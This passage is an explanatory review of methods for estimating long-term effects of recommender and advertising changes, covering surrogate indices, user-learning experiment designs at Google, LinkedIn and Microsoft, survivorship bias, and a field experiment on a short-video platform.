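The study provides little evidence about slow changes in users, because it ended at 63 days and the first 14 of those days were part of the outcome being predicted. If a new version took six months to change what people wanted to watch, neither the prediction nor the 63-day measurement would detect it.

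Pandora, an American music streaming service, ran a much longer experiment that varied how many adverts almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Nine groups each got a different combination of three, four or six advert breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break. The group assigned the most adverts actually heard 84% more per hour than the group assigned the fewest.

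At first, 1% more adverts reduced listening by about 0.02%. The effect grew for more than a year and levelled off at about 0.07%. A one- or two-month test would have given the right sign but could have understated the final effect by a factor of three. Sigerson and colleagues also cite Pandora as a case where effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Most of the drop came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or had stopped using it, rather than from shorter listening on the days they used it. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners gradually noticed the change in quality and adjusted their habits. This would partly be a change in beliefs about the service, and it could happen without anyone coming to like music less or dislike adverts more.

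How long a test must run also depends on the outcome measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. It again took more than a year for the effect of adverts on listening to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have learned the same things without an experiment. They took the 18 million listeners in the control group, who had all been on the same advertising policy but had still heard different numbers of adverts, and applied several standard statistical methods:

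| Method | Estimated change in listening time from one more advert per hour |
|---|---|
| The experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for past use, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Comparison using differences in advertisers' demand between places and age groups | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods gave worse answers. One likely reason is that advertisers limited how often one person could hear the same advert. People who listened for many hours ran out of adverts, so heavy listening led to light advertising, as well as light advertising leading to heavy listening. The non-experimental estimates also got the direction of the effect on subscriptions wrong. They predicted that more adverts would lead fewer people to pay for the version without adverts, but in the experiment more people paid.

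These methods estimated the effect of adverts, whereas an index estimates how early behaviour relates to later outcomes, so their errors do not apply directly to indices. But the first step in building an index usually relies on the same type of data. At the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues, media companies doubted that they could remove the confounding between early and later engagement, since some people have more free time. Even so, a biased index can still lead to mostly the right choice of versions, and two organisations reported that effects on their indices were highly correlated with long-run effects in tests.

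### Failures that are hard to detect

A surrogate index often gives a narrower margin of error than a direct measurement of the outcome, because it leaves out the variation in outcomes that early behaviour cannot explain. The narrower margin is useful if the conditions hold, but if they fail, the estimate is biased despite its precision.

Chen studied this problem in tests where some long-term outcomes are already known. People join such a test over several weeks, so the company knows the outcomes of those who joined first while it waits for the rest. It can then compare the index with an estimate that uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions. A large difference between the two suggests that surrogacy has failed.

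In simulations, some violations were large enough to make the index's margins of error unreliable but too small for this check to detect in most datasets. Raising the number of people from 10,000 to 100,000 made smaller violations detectable. But it also narrowed the margins of error, so smaller violations were enough to make them unreliable, and a range of harmful violations still went undetected.

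Chen found the same problem in real data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Chen hid some of the known outcomes at random and re-estimated them from early signals. The index was off by 24.9% on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark effect only 7.2% of the time. The check raised a warning in only 11% of the repetitions, but it detected a similar violation in an advertising dataset with almost 14 million users.

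Chen recommends the corrected estimate as the main analysis, with the index as a secondary one. The correction needs enough known outcomes from people who are typical of everyone in the test. It became unreliable when the outcome was rare. It also cannot help a company predict next year's behaviour from a test that began two weeks ago, because nobody in that test has a known outcome yet.

### Why a permanent change is harder to predict

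The job programme in Riverside gave people help for a time, and researchers then followed what happened. A new ranking algorithm usually stays in place after the test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the ordinary surrogate index answers the wrong question in this case. Let $Y_T$ be the outcome at a distant time $T$. The index estimates

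$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_T(\text{new during the test, then old}) - Y_T(\text{old throughout})\big],$$

while the company wants to know

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_T(\text{new throughout}) - Y_T(\text{old throughout})\big].$$

Suppose two readers behave identically during a two-week test, then one spends the next 50 weeks with the new ranking and the other with the old one. If the ranking they see during those 50 weeks affects whether they stay, knowing which ranking each reader has helps predict the outcome, even though their surrogates are the same. Surrogacy therefore fails, however many things the company measured in the first two weeks.

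Measuring trust would not be enough to correct the earlier prediction. Suppose the new ranking immediately raises clicks from 5 to 6, but lowers trust by 0.02 points a week. After two weeks, trust has fallen by 0.04, so an index that includes trust predicts a gain of $2 - 5 \times 0.04 = 1.8$ points. After 50 weeks, trust has fallen by 1 point, and the true effect is the same loss of 3 points as before. The prediction is wrong even though trust was measured accurately, because most of the fall in trust came after the measurement.

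Huang and colleagues propose making the prediction in stages. The company uses the test data to build a model, separately for each version, of how a user's measurements in one period lead to her measurements in the next. It then feeds each period's predicted measurements back into the model to predict the next period's, until it reaches the date it cares about. In the example, the company could use the model to project the weekly fall in trust beyond the end of the test.

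They tried this on two long experiments in the search function of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media service. One tested a new set of shortcuts for seven weeks, with about 1.3 million users. Using data from the first two weeks, the staged method overestimated the week-seven effect by about 5%. Assuming that the early effect would stay constant gave a much lower figure, because the real effect had grown. Across both experiments, the staged method had on average 59.8% less bias than two simpler methods.

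With three or four weeks of data from the seven-week test, however, the staged method had a higher mean squared error, which counts random scatter as well as bias, than assuming a constant effect. It also needs two strong assumptions. The measurements in each period must capture everything about the user's past exposure that matters later, and the step from one period to the next must follow the same rule throughout. Both assumptions fail if a reader's tastes slowly change and the measurements don't reflect it, because she may respond to the same stories differently in month ten than she did in week two.

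### Learning from many past experiments

A company that has kept data from enough past experiments can learn directly how early effects turn into later ones. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, do this with 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. They treat each experiment, rather than each user, as one data point. To predict a new test's effect on day 55, their method finds the past experiments with the most similar early effects, fits a line relating their daily effects in the first 20 days to their effect on day 55, and applies that line to the new test.

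The method does not need surrogacy, because the past effects already include whatever the short-term measurements missed. If rankings with more enticing headlines had usually gained clicks and then lost readers, the line could reflect that. DoorDash also had a reason not to rely on an ordinary index. The levels of its metrics fluctuated a lot from day to day, but the differences between versions were steadier, so a model of how levels change over time would be a poor guide to how effects change.

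The prediction still depends on the new test resembling the old ones. Sigerson and colleagues report a warning from the workshop that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-run outcome once teams start to aim at it. Suppose past tests show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day would rise, but activity on day 60 might not change.

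Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If the group on a new version happens to include more heavy users, both the early and the late effect will look too high. Across many tests with small or even no real effects, such chance imbalances create a correlation between the measured early and late effects. One remedy is to split the users of each test at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. This helps because the halves have the same real effect but different chance imbalances.

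Noise is a problem even when the company can observe the outcome it wants. According to *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), most changes to a recommender affect retention so little that only very large tests can detect the effect. Chou proposes basing decisions on a weighted average of the measured effects on a proxy and on retention. The best weights come from past experiments and shift towards retention as the test gets larger. This improves decisions about retention within the test period, but does not measure retention beyond it.

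### Can an index predict a change in preferences?

All of these methods rely on past cases in which someone measured the outcome. An index fitted to visits after a year can only be expected to predict visits. To predict how much a ranking will change readers' taste for alarming news, a company needs data from past readers whose taste for such news was measured after a similar period. Later clicks cannot replace that measurement, because many combinations of preferences and beliefs could produce the same clicks.

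A single measurement would be enough to fit an index, but it might not be a good one. Suppose a news app surveys readers a year after they joined and finds that those who clicked on many alarming stories in their first two weeks now value such stories highly. The early clicks may have led to this taste, or the readers may have had it when they joined. Someone using an index fitted to these data could mistake readers' original tastes for effects of the app.

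A long experiment that assigned rankings at random and measured preferences at the end would avoid this confusion. Sigerson and colleagues report that no company can validate an index without long experiments, and that even a few are valuable. Learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and the workshop participants said that many organisations have too few even for ordinary business outcomes.

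The short-term measurements must also distinguish a change in taste from other changes. An index that used only the overall click rate on alarming stories could not do this, because that rate also rises when the app shows more local alarming stories. Recording clicks on local and non-local alarming stories separately would help, but the company would still have to measure readers' tastes later to learn how much of an early rise in appetite lasts.

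## Which experiments can show that users' responses have changed?

An index can predict a change in users only if someone has already measured that change in earlier users. An A/B test run for several months can show whether the difference between the groups grows or shrinks, but it can't isolate the change in users. A difference in month three partly reflects how people respond to the version they are looking at, and months of exposure may also have changed how readily they respond. Engineers at Google developed two designs that separate these effects.

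### Why a longer A/B test is not enough

User learning is any change in people's responses that comes from long exposure to a version of a service. The term includes changes in taste, which people would not ordinarily call learning.

Suppose a news app compares its old ranking, A, with a new one, B. In the first week, readers on A click on 10.0% of the stories they see, and readers on B click on 12.0%. By week twelve, readers on A still click on 10.0%, but readers on B click on 11.4%. The readers on B may have become less inclined to click, or B's advantage may have shrunk for some other reason. In the second case, readers who first saw B in week twelve would also click on 11.4%.

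Sigerson and colleagues list some of the many possible reasons of this kind: seasonal effects, the best content running out, and "pull-forward" effects, in which people merely do something sooner than they otherwise would have. Engineers may also have updated another part of the app in a way that affects B more than A.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe this problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, which covers Google's tests of search adverts. They wanted to measure "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", a fall or rise in people's general readiness to click on adverts. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for changes in the immediate effect with a statistical model, because too many things could alter that effect and it was hard to predict which would. The learned changes were also often so small that the result would have depended mostly on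 the model's assumptions.

Sorting users by how many days they have used the new version does not solve the problem either. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, point out that the people with the most days of use are probably the most loyal. If loyal users react differently to the new version, the effect will seem to change with exposure even if each person's response stays the same.

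### Two designs that isolate user learning

Both of Google's designs compare people who see the same version at the same time but have different histories. In the news app, an evaluator who used both might get these results:

| Group | Version they see now | Stories clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control readers, who have always had A | A | 10.0% |
| Fresh readers, who have had A until today | B | 12.0% |
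| Long-exposed readers, who have had B for twelve weeks | B | 11.4% |
| Long-exposed readers just after their return to A | A | 9.4% |

The first design follows the A/B test with a post-period, in which both groups get the same version. The long-exposed readers return to A and click on 9.4% of stories, while the control readers click on 10.0%. Both groups now have the same ranking in the same week, so the difference of −0.6 points must come from the earlier twelve weeks. Hohnhold and colleagues also use a pre-period, with the same version for both groups before the test, to check that the groups were alike to begin with.

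A post-period gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. Readers may also start to readjust as soon as they return to A, so a late measurement will understate what they had learned. Repeated measurements can show how long the difference lasts. A recommender that has built up different profiles of the two groups may also show them different stories even when both groups are using the same version.

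The second design gives results while the test is still running, by comparing long-exposed users with fresh ones. Google usually identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. Each day, it gave the new version for one day to a new random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise got the old version. In the news app, fresh readers click on 12.0% of B's stories and long-exposed readers on 11.4%, again a difference of −0.6 percentage points. Because both groups are measured on the same day, a holiday or software update affects both.

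The full set of results splits B's effect into two parts:

- The immediate effect is $12.0 - 10.0 = +2.0$ points.
- User learning is $11.4 - 12.0 = -0.6$ points.
- The total effect after twelve weeks is $11.4 - 10.0 = +1.4$ points.

The two designs agree here because the example assumes additivity, which means that learning changes a reader's click rate by the same number of points whichever version she sees. In symbols,

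$$y = \beta_t + \tau b + \delta e,$$

where $\beta_t$ is the control group's click rate at time $t$, $b$ is 1 if the reader now sees B, and $e$ is 1 if she has had B for a long time. Here $\tau$ is the immediate effect and $\delta$ is user learning.

Additivity may be false. If long exposure instead reduced every click rate by 5%, the long-exposed readers would still click on 11.4% under B, but on 9.5% after returning to A. Few experiments could distinguish this from the 9.4% expected under additivity. The error could also be much larger. If B added a box of suggested stories and readers learned to ignore it, the post-period would show no learning because A has no such box, though the comparison with fresh readers had correctly shown a change of −0.6 percentage points.

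LinkedIn used the second design to test how many adverts to put in its feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company varied the minimum gap between adverts from three posts to nine, where the usual gap was six. About a million members had each gap for the whole test. The fresh users came from a pool of about 50 million, who each had a 0.42% chance of getting the changed gap, so about 210,000 got it at a time and the rest got the usual one. If LinkedIn drew the fresh users once a day, each member would get the changed gap about once in eight months, too rarely to learn much from it.

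Members who saw more adverts became less likely to click on any one of them, and members who saw fewer became more likely to. These learned changes were much smaller than the immediate effects, and most were still developing after three months.

### What Google found

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of search adverts. In each case, people's readiness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off. An exponential curve described this reasonably well:

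$$\delta(t) = \delta_\infty\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right),$$

where $\delta_\infty$ is the final amount of learning and $\lambda$ is its speed. The same speed fitted all ten changes.

A company can use a curve like this to estimate learning that has not happened yet. If half of the remaining learning in the news app takes place every six weeks, three quarters of it will have happened by week twelve. A measured −0.6 at that point implies a final −0.8, so B's total effect will settle at +1.2 points instead of +1.4. The estimate depends on the curve being accurate, and a single speed may not suit everyone, since LinkedIn's less active members seemed to adjust more slowly than its daily users. That finding is weaker than LinkedIn's main results because it comes from a comparison with members on the usual gap, not with fresh users.

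Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on caused the changes in how readily they clicked. People clicked more readily after good adverts and less readily after bad ones. Quality was measured by the advert's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. Google built models that used these measures to predict how people would respond to other changes in its advert system. The effects of changes to page layout were much harder to predict.

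Each data point in these models was a study that usually ran for about three months, so there were few data points. Hohnhold and colleagues note that a model with many variables can easily fit so few points by chance, and that studies of similar changes make its predictions look more accurate than they are. They preferred simple models that people could interpret.

Google acted on the results by changing its advert-ranking formula in 2011 to put more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking, and by cutting the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. It extended one of the cuts to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks, so each week's newcomers could serve as a fresh group. People clicked on a larger share of the adverts as soon as there were fewer, a first-order change that occurred because the remaining adverts were better. The share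 then kept rising the longer people had the new version, which is user learning.

In its antitrust case against Google, the US Department of Justice (2023) made public internal company slides that describe another large cut in adverts, called Melting Pot. Google raised the minimum an advert had to reach in the auction to appear. Revenue per search fell sharply and recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. The slides also attribute a rise of about 0.4% in the number of searches to user learning. A two-week test would have recorded mainly the loss of revenue.

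The slides also give a formula for an advert's long-term value, which is the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance of a click, minus a "blindness" cost. The auction score therefore came to include an effect on users that it had previously left out. Google could add this effect because it had measured it and was losing money from it. A recommender might change its users in ways that are neither measured nor costly to the company running it.

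### Measuring learning without a fresh group

Google's designs need extra groups of users and changes to the software that runs experiments. Sadeghi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed a method that uses only an ordinary A/B test. If $T_t$ and $C_t$ are the averages for the new and old versions in period $t$, the estimate of learning is

$$\hat\delta_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1).$$

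Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. In the news app, it is $(11.4 - 12.0) - (10.0 - 10.0) = -0.6$. If a big news event in week twelve raised everyone's click rate by one percentage point, that week's figures would be 12.4% and 11.0%, and the estimate would still be −0.6.

The method fails if the event also changes how much better B is than A. Suppose B's immediate advantage fell from 2.0 points to 1.5 that week. Long-exposed readers would then click on $11.0 + 1.5 - 0.6 = 11.9\%$ of stories, and the estimate would be $(11.9 - 12.0) - (11.0 - 10.0) = -1.1$. Fresh readers would click on 12.5%, so comparing long-exposed readers with fresh ones would still give the right answer, −0.6.

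Sadeghi and colleagues say that time-related changes large enough to cause serious errors are rare in practice, whereas Google's engineers thought that even small ones could hide a change in users' responses. Both may be right about their own experiments. In Microsoft's examples, users' adjustment was about as large as the original effect, so a small error mattered less than it would have in LinkedIn's test, where the adjustment was only a small fraction of the immediate effect.

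One of Microsoft's examples replaced a button for Outlook.com on the msn.com homepage with a button for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase shrank day by day. To test for learning, Sadeghi and colleagues split each user's time in the experiment into two halves, counting from when that user entered, and compared the change between the halves with the change in the control group. The increase in clicks fell significantly between the halves (p = 0.0083). The researchers believe that users kept clicking because they expected to reach Outlook.com, until they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

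Their other example shows that the method can detect a change even when users have learned nothing. After an update, about 300,000 users of a Microsoft application saw a special page describing what was new, and a similar number saw the regular page with a small notice. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the first group over the first three days, but the difference was not significant in the second or third week. The estimate of learning was highly significant in the first week. But the special page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated application, and everyone saw the regular page after that, so the difference would have faded even if nobody's responses had changed.

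The method's main advantage is precision. Suppose a company divides $n$ users equally into $k$ groups and switches one group after another to the new version, so that there is a fresh group in every period. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the metric between users and $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's behaviour in two periods, the variances of the two estimates are

$$\frac{2k\sigma^2}{n} \text{ with fresh groups}, \qquad \frac{8(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} \text{ with difference-in-differences}.$$

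With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, using fresh groups makes the variance seven times as large. A company with a very large pool of users can avoid most of this disadvantage by drawing fresh users at random each day, as Google and LinkedIn did.

A newer method gets more out of a test that people join over time. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, start from the fact that such a test contains many pairs of fresh and exposed groups. On day 5, users who joined on day 0 have had the new version for five days longer than users who are joining that day. On day 6, the same is true of those who joined on day 1. If $T_j^d$ is the average on day $d$ for people who joined the new version on day $j$, each pair gives an estimate of $t$ days' learning:

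$$\hat\delta_k(t) = T_k^{\,t+k} - T_{t+k}^{\,t+k}.$$

The method averages these estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Simionato and colleagues tested it in 100 simulations, which added artificial effects to the real clicks of 41,768 users:

| Method | Average width of the 95% confidence interval for learning | Average error in the long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh-against-exposed comparison per day | 0.76 | 0.15 |
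| Difference-in-differences | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Multi-cohort | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The intervals became much narrower, but the estimates of the long-term effect improved only slightly, since they also depend on extending a curve beyond the data. Difference-in-differences was the least precise method here because it used only the people who joined on the first day.

The simulations assigned joining dates at random. In a real test, people usually join when they first visit, so the most frequent visitors tend to join first. An evaluator who compares early and late joiners could mistake a difference between frequent and occasional visitors for learning. Google's daily random draw avoids this problem as long as the evaluator compares people who were equally likely to visit that day.

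### When users leave

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start of a test, but they can become different if the new version drives some people away, which can look like learning. Suppose nobody's responses change during the twelve weeks on B, but a tenth of the readers find B annoying and leave. If those readers used to click on 15.4% of stories under A, the remaining readers click on $(10.0 - 0.1 \times 15.4)/0.9 = 9.4\%$ under A. The post-period would then show the same difference of −0.6 percentage points as in the earlier example.

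Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) list this survivorship bias among the problems they met in long tests at Microsoft, in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. They warn that such problems can contribute more to a long-run result than the version being tested does.

Click data from before the test helps to detect the bias. If the long-exposed readers who stayed had already clicked on only 9.4% of stories before the test, departures can explain the gap. An evaluator can also count everyone assigned to each version and record zero clicks for those who have left. This keeps the groups comparable, but the resulting measure, total clicks per person, combines departures with changes in the people who stay.

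Simionato and colleagues report two figures for this reason. The first, the long-term effect, counts only people who are still active. For the second, the change in lifetime value, they multiply clicks per active user by the share of users still active, add up the results over all future days, and subtract the same sum for the old version. Their example is a streaming service that puts an advert between videos. In 100 simulations, the adverts attracted extra clicks that soon faded, and on average about a fifth of the users eventually left because of the adverts.

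An ordinary analysis of the first week showed a gain of 0.32 in clicks, and the estimated long-term effect was 0.02, so the adverts looked harmless or slightly beneficial. But lifetime value fell by 0.70. This figure measures the value the company lost when users left, not whether the remaining users changed. To determine that, the evaluator still has to assume that the people who left would have responded like those who stayed, or correct for the difference.

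Departures can also make a short test misleading about the service as a whole. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that new users keep joining and old users keep leaving. In one of Ma's examples, the recommender serves half of the newcomers well, with a quality score of 0.75, and the other half badly, with a score of 0.25. A new version raises the lower score to about 0.44 and reduces the higher one to about 0.70. The model implies these results:

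| | Old version | New version in a one-period test | New version in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality users receive | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users who leave each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users, with the old version at 100 | 100 | | 96.5 |

The test looks good on both measures, but the service ends up with fewer users and lower average quality. Well-served users stay for a long time, so if they start leaving at a slightly higher rate, the service eventually loses many of them. If the company gives the new version to everyone, the number of users rises for two periods and falls below its old level only in the seventh. Nobody's preferences, beliefs or way of responding changes in this model. Ma presents no data from a real service, but the example shows that even a reversal over many months may reflect only a change in who uses the service.

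### Lost identifiers, small effects and influence between users

A long test depends on identifying the same people throughout, and cookies are unreliable for this because people delete them, use several browsers and switch between a phone and a laptop. Someone in the long-exposed group may therefore have spent much of the test on version A. If three in ten of the long-exposed readers had mostly A, a learned effect of −0.6 will look like about −0.42.

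One remedy is to analyse only identifiers that already existed when the test began. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment that kept users in the same groups from day 1 to day 78 to capture learning. Google analysed all identifiers and then repeated the analysis with only those older than the experiment. People who logged in or out, or reset their cookies, still counted as different users afterwards. The remedy also over-represents people who rarely delete cookies, who may not be typical.

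Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether some peculiarity of long-lived cookies might explain their results. They think this unlikely because the quality of past adverts predicted the changes, and there is no obvious reason why it would predict a fault in the cookies. They also checked that larger changes to the adverts produced larger responses.

Learned effects are usually small, so detecting them requires many users. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so detecting the −0.6 in the news app takes about 11 times as many readers as detecting the immediate +2.0. Even with a million members in each long-exposed group, LinkedIn had to average its results over 28 days because clicks on adverts are rare.

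Users can also influence each other. If readers on B develop a taste for alarming stories and send them to friends on A, the friends may develop the same taste, and the difference between the groups will then understate B's effect. Sadeghi and colleagues note that one person with two devices can cause a similar problem by appearing in both groups.

Other effects reach both groups equally, so a test that randomly assigns users cannot detect them. Hohnhold and colleagues give the example of advertisers who react to a change in the auction. On a news app, publishers might write more alarming headlines once they notice that ranking B favours them, and readers in both groups would see those headlines.

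### What exactly has changed?

If an experiment controls for these problems, a difference between newly exposed and long-exposed users shows that exposure has changed how readily people click. This is much stronger evidence than a trend in a log, which could also result from a change in the items on offer. But the published studies mostly concern adverts and buttons, so an evaluator who wanted to know whether a recommender had changed its users would need to apply these designs to the content it recommends.

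The result would also depend on which clicks the evaluator counted, because users could switch from science stories to crime stories without changing their overall click rate.

Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning only for whole groups. A learned effect of −0.6 points could mean that every reader had become slightly less likely to click, or that 6% of readers had become 10 points less likely to click. It could also be the net result of large changes in opposite directions.

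Even a precise estimate for one type of story would not show whether readers' beliefs or preferences had changed, since a change in either could reduce their clicks. In the msn.com test, clicks almost certainly fell because people's beliefs changed, as they had been mistaken about where the button led. But the researchers inferred this from what they knew about the button, and boredom could have caused the same fall in clicks.

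Google's results also suggest a change in beliefs. People who have seen useful adverts have reason to expect the next one to be useful, which would explain why the quality of past adverts mattered so much. But they might just have got into the habit of looking at that part of the page, without any view about what they would find there. Google did not need to know which explanation was right to decide how many adverts to show, because it loses the same revenue from a lost click either way.

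## How can a changed user be told apart from a changed recommender?

When an A/B test of a recommender ends and both groups return to the same version, they may still see different recommendations, because each user's profile keeps what the recommender learned during the test. For example, two readers who open the same news app on the same morning, with the same ranking software, can get different stories because one of them spent the previous twelve weeks on a ranking that showed her a lot of crime.

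If the readers who had the crime-heavy ranking still click on more crime stories than the others after the test, they may have acquired a taste for them. Or they may always have had that taste and the test produced the app's first data on it, in which case only the app's profiles of them have changed.

Comparing long-exposed users with fresh ones, as Google and LinkedIn did for adverts, has the same weakness when applied to a personalised feed. The long-exposed users' profiles have been trained on twelve weeks of stories from the new ranking and the fresh users' profiles on none, so the same ranking shows the two groups different stories.

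A reader and her recommender influence each other, so a change in either can cause a change in the other. Evidence that the recommender's profile of the reader has changed is therefore not evidence that the reader has stayed the same.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang report a field experiment in which changes in users are hard to tell apart from changes in the recommender. It ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users and puts about 400 videos a day in a typical user's feed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users. The boost applied only between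 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group, all of them active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated users got a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group, who could still come across one without the boost. The treated group then used the app more:

| Period | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
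| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| First week afterwards | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Fourth week afterwards | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Eighth week afterwards | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The late-night effect was statistically significant in every week. The lasting effect on overall use is much less certain, because it was significant only at the 10% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign.

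These averages include the many treated users who never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign. That is a surprisingly large response to one short video, and the estimate relies on the assumption that the campaign affected only people who saw a reminder.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had detected a taste that people already had. In their argument, the recommender starts by underestimating how much a user likes celebrity content. It rarely shows her any, so her ordinary behaviour provides little evidence to correct the estimate. The boost makes it show her more. If she responds well, that evidence is strong enough to change what it recommends after the campaign.

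Several results support this account. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and among them the treated users behaved like the control group, so the boost seems to have affected only people who used the app during those hours. The treated group's feeds also stayed different after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared with celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. Viewing of live-streams, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, didn't change.

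The share of celebrity videos in the feed rose most, by 1.1% and 1.7%, among users who had previously been getting a moderate amount of them, but the differences from users who had been getting the most were not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had the most left to learn about the moderate group, but the lack of a significant difference weakens this evidence.

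### Do the data exclude a change in the users?

The experiment gives good evidence that the feed changed. Whether the users changed too is harder to say, partly because the researchers' formal model assumes that they didn't. In the model, $\theta$ is a user's taste for celebrity content, $\lambda$ is the share of such content in the feed, and the quality of the match is

$$A = 1 - (\theta - \lambda)^2.$$

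People watch more when $A$ is higher. In one of the paper's examples, the user's taste $\theta$ is 0.9 and the recommender raises the feed $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.85, so $A$ rises from 0.84 to 0.9975. But $A$ depends only on the gap between taste and feed. If the feed had stayed at 0.5 and the user's taste had moved from 0.9 to 0.55, $A$ would have risen by the same amount. The model excludes this possibility by keeping $\theta$ fixed.

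The data contain a hint that something may have happened on the users' side. Luo and colleagues split what people watched into two factors:

$$\text{videos watched} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that the user watched}.$$

The recommender determines the first factor directly. The second rose in nearly every category, which could mean that the recommender chose better or that users had become keener to watch. If the reminders had acted as adverts for celebrity content, the second factor should have risen most in related categories, but the researchers found no significant relationship of that kind (p = 0.23). They conclude that the recommender had probably become better at choosing videos within each category.

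The researchers concede that they can't fully rule out a general rise in people's willingness to engage, but they point out that live-streams didn't benefit and that the boost changed at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations. Neither point rules out a narrower change, such as a habit of scrolling through short videos in bed. The researchers reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of rearranging the feed across 38 categories. But the platform's scores take the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may get more games and fewer books because that is what other viewers want at 3 a.m.

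A habit would also fit the late-night effect being the largest and lasting longest. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, far less than the share of games did, which is a little odd if the main discovery was a taste for celebrities. The recommender probably learned something, but we can't tell from these data how much of the extra use came from that.

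### Is it harder to change one's mind than it used to be?

The same ambiguity affects studies that track users for decades without an experiment. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure called Barrier-to-Exit and tried it on film ratings. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before a recommender registers a change in her preferences. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

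For each category, such as thrillers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Multiply each of the user's ratings in a period by how well the book fits the category, and add up the results. This is her score for the category.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below her recent average score.
3. If her score goes above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one, count this as a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of her scores in between.

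A reader whose scores between the two crossings were 12, 9 and 7 would have a barrier of 28. After accounting for how many ratings people gave, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years.

The sample is very unusual, however. The dataset covers about 15 million users, but only 50,626 of them, roughly one in 300, had more than 20 ratings and a change of preference by this definition. Rystrøm warns that the result applies only to these very active reviewers. The selection also leaves out anyone who never crossed from one threshold to the other, so any readers whom a recommender had completely trapped in a category would have no barrier score.

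The calculation doesn't use any data on what Amazon recommended, either. A higher barrier could mean that Amazon's recommender had become slower to adjust when tastes changed, that readers changed their tastes more gradually, or that they gave higher ratings, since the barrier is a sum of ratings. Rystrøm adds that purchases and browsing probably shaped Amazon's recommendations more than ratings did, and does not consider the result a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

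Researchers can use automated accounts, or bots, to measure how long a recommender keeps suggesting the same kind of video after a user stops watching it, because a script fixes what each bot watches. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had pairs of bots watch the same videos, taken from the history of a real person who watched mostly far-right news. One bot then continued with that person's history while the other switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the second bot's sidebar within about 30 videos, whether it had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history.

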